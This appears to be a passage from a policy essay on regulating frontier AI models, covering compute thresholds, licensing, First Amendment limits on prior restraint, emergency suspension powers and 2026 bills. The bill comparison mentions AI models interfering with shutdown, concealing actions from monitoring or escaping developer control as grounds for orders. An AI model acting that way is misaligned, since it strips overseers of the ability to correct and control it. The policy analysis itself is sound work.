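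> 6. Every 1 July the regulator publishes the threshold for the following calendar year. It is one-tenth of the median of the five largest training runs that developers reported for the previous year, and it never falls.

If those five runs used 0.8, 1, 2, 3 and 9 times $10^{27}$ operations, the median would be $2 \times 10^{27}$ and the new threshold $2 \times 10^{26}$. Tripling the largest run would not change the threshold. This gives developers a stable method, although the result still depends on their rivals' runs. Under this method, developing a known dangerous capability will eventually take less compute than the threshold, so the regulator must keep the evaluation scores in clause 2 fixed to catch it.

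The FRONTIER Act likewise lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and requires a published review at least every two years. Developers would know that the threshold could only rise, but not by how much, because the bill has no formula.

> 7. The regulator applies this law and its published guidance to every developer alike, and may not penalize a developer for following them. It accepts a count made under another jurisdiction's rules if it has listed those rules as equivalent.

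This helps meet the tests of generality, congruence and consistency, but a regulator that finds a mistake in its guidance must still follow that guidance until the next revision takes effect.

### From planning to release

Suppose a developer is planning a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training data. In January it estimates pre-training at

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) = 8.64 \times 10^{25}$$

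operations. Writing synthetic text will add $0.40 \times 10^{25}$ and reinforcement learning $0.60 \times 10^{25}$, for a total of $9.64 \times 10^{25}$. But a separate model will score the attempts during reinforcement learning, which takes another $0.50 \times 10^{25}$ and would bring the total to $1.014 \times 10^{26}$. The developer is unsure whether to count this, so it asks for a ruling.

In February the regulator answers that scoring does not count, because it neither updates the released model's parameters nor prepares its data. The developer now knows it can do 60 per cent more reinforcement learning than planned before it crosses the threshold. It records its estimate and starts training in April.

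In August the team decides to double the reinforcement learning because the results are so good. The total rises to $1.024 \times 10^{26}$. The developer notifies the regulator within 14 days and has 60 days to complete its security plan and arrange testing. It owes no penalty for the months since April.

In October the model completes 240 of the 500 evaluation tasks, so the duties still depend on its compute and remain in force. The developer publishes its test results and releases the model in November. It could have avoided the remaining duties by waiting until January, when the threshold rises to $2 \times 10^{26}$. Any threshold that rises on a fixed date has this weakness, though two months of lost sales would probably cost more than the paperwork.

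In January the developer knew the legal consequences of each possible outcome and the longest that each official decision could take, even though it could not have known how well reinforcement learning would work or how the model would score.

### Permission before training or release

None of these clauses makes a developer wait for permission, though some proposals would. A 2024 Senate bill, available on GovInfo, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud services. Mark and Scher (2025), in *GOVERNING AI R&D*, consider requiring approval before training a model, before publishing its parameters, and before offering access to it over the internet.

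Mark and Scher take examples from three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration monitors a drug from early research through clinical trials and after it reaches the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor and permission to operate it.

Under the two-step procedure for licensing US nuclear plants, a utility could finish a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. AI developers worry about the same problem. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also offered a combined licence, which lists before construction the tests that the finished plant must pass.

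A model licence could work the same way. The regulator would approve the training plan and list the tests, and the developer would have a right to release a model that passed them unless the regulator proved a new danger. This would also meet Mark and Scher's recommendation that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when. However, nuclear engineers know much more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail, so a list fixed before training might omit the most important test.

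### Safeguards from film censorship

In the United States, requiring a licence to release a model might also count as a prior restraint, a legal barrier that stops speech before it happens. The leading case on safeguards for such licences is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the procedure gave exhibitors too little protection.

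Under *Freedman*, a film censor must either grant a licence promptly or go to court and prove that the law can forbid the film. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide quickly. Maryland had made the exhibitor responsible for suing, and one earlier appeal had taken six months. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court added that a licensing official needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Later decisions relaxed some of these requirements for licences that do not depend on the content of the speech, so a licence based on a model's hacking ability might need fewer safeguards than one based on the opinions in its output.

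Whether any of this applies to AI models depends partly on whether their weights, or parameters, are speech. The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court treated software as speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed with respect to source code and found that the export rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards, but the court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

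Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights resemble object code, since they tell a computer what to do and nobody can read billions of them for meaning. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and change them, and a court might see that as academic communication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

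Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing of models even if models are speech, because the procedure can include enough safeguards. They expect classifying AI research as secret to be harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Vagle's advice is sound even if courts decide that model weights are not speech. Clear grounds, a prompt decision and a court hearing are much the same protections that Waldron wants for anyone facing official power. Putting the burden of proof on the government is harder to apply to AI, because without a record of AI disasters the government may be unable to prove a danger that is real. A fair division of the burden would require the developer to prove that it ran the required tests honestly, and the government to prove the danger if it wanted to stop a model that had passed.

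### An emergency power

Even a well-designed licence will sometimes let through a model that turns out to be dangerous. The government then needs to act within hours, but under limits set in advance:

> The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model for up to 14 days on finding that its use creates an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and that no narrower measure would prevent this. The order includes written reasons and a way to comply that the developer can carry out in the time allowed. It lasts longer than 14 days only if the government persuades a court to extend it, for up to 90 days at a time. The Secretary publishes the order within 7 days and the full reasons within a year, withholding only what would help an attacker. Officials may not use any other power to withdraw a model because of its capabilities.

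This follows *Freedman* by allowing a short restraint before a court hearing but requiring the government to go to court to prolong it. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026 if it had evidence of a risk on this scale. But it could not have demanded that the company sort its users by citizenship within ninety minutes, and it would have needed a judge's approval for the last four of the eighteen days.

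These limits have drawbacks. Fourteen days is a short time to test a model and prepare a case, and the judge may not understand the evidence. The power also does not cover serious dangers that are not imminent, which would have to wait for an ordinary rule. Publishing the order might alert attackers to a flaw, although they would already have noticed that the model was gone.

The Center for American Progress has called for a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. An automatic expiry date would limit the power more reliably than an override, because Congress would have to pass the override as a law, which the president could veto.

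### Bills before Congress in 2026

The two House bills would create different emergency powers.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Compute worth more than $100 million, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the system |
| Grounds for an order | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, interference with a shutdown, or concealment from monitoring |
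| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Court review | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not required |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the model power. Commerce would have to explain its orders in writing, state what would end them, and carry the burden of proof at a hearing inside the department. The Act's main weakness is that court review comes late. Orders start as provisional, and until Commerce issues a final order, courts can review them only on constitutional grounds. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 might get a decision on day 40. A restriction as short as the one in June would be over before an ordinary legal challenge could begin. After a final order, the developer would still have to sue, and the court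 would consider only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill also bars officials from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because officials could describe the danger as a lesser threat to national security. The model power closes this gap by referring to the AI model's capabilities.

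The FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers at least every six months, rather than license models. The assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. Such a vague standard does limited harm while assessors can only recommend changes and report to the government, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a release. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, without the three-year limit in the sponsors' June proposal.

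The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to plan around. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million buys about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If prices halve every two years, the same amount will buy $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ after four years. The Secretary determines the price, but the bill doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or a later one. Every year, the Secretary must also update the definitions of who and what the law covers.

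*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, described a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that officials could not act until an incident had occurred, but broader in that a model hiding a trivial action from a monitoring program would count as one. In that case, the developer's only protection would be the requirement that the response be "proportionate". An order would have no end date, and an appeal would fail if the Secretary did not answer it within five days.

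Anthropic's proposal, which Politico published in October, would give the government the least power to stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

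Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government would have to prove a model's risk to a court before blocking it. This would strongly protect developers from arbitrary orders. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the requirement could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A judge can issue an urgent order within a day, so the delay might be short, but the government would have to gather convincing evidence while people were using the model. A better compromise is to let the government block a model first and go to court within two weeks.

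*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the draft bill a translation of the company's existing ideas, shared with a few congressional offices. The company has promised to revise it.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. Lieu and Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

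Semafor's sources thought only a bill by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on its text, which the senators had not made public. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Speed, gaming and secrecy

Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The model rule avoids some of this delay, because the threshold changes by formula, evaluation results can bring a model under the rule within 45 days, and the emergency power takes effect immediately. The rule is slowest when a new danger is serious but not imminent and no existing evaluation measures it. The regulator would then have to develop a test and wait 180 days before applying it to new runs. The regulator could shorten that wait by matching the notice period to the work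 developers must do. A developer needs only a few weeks to run one more test before release, so 60 days' notice would be enough, even for a model already in training.

Developers will also try to stay just under the threshold. Most that do so by training less will have weaker models, and the evaluations should catch the exceptions. The legislature could require a one-page compute report from any developer that uses more than half the threshold amount, which would show whether totals were clustering just below the threshold.

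Publishing the evaluations creates a different opportunity, because a developer could train its model on the questions. To prevent this, the regulator could write 1,000 tasks, publish a random half for practice and keep the other half for the official test. A developer could then predict its result, but not exactly. For a model that completes about half the tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

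$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 3.2\%$$

so the scores could easily differ by six percentage points through chance alone. A developer near the limit would still face some uncertainty, but much less than under a wholly secret test.

For some dangers, even practice questions would reveal too much. A task that tested the hardest step in making a virus would show an attacker which step to work on. In those cases the regulator could publish only the required score, the general subject and the procedure. It could then test the model on request before the developer committed to a release date. If the developer challenged the result, a judge could examine the secret questions in private. Foreign governments would still learn roughly what level of capability worried the regulator, but they could learn much of that anyway by watching which models it restricted.
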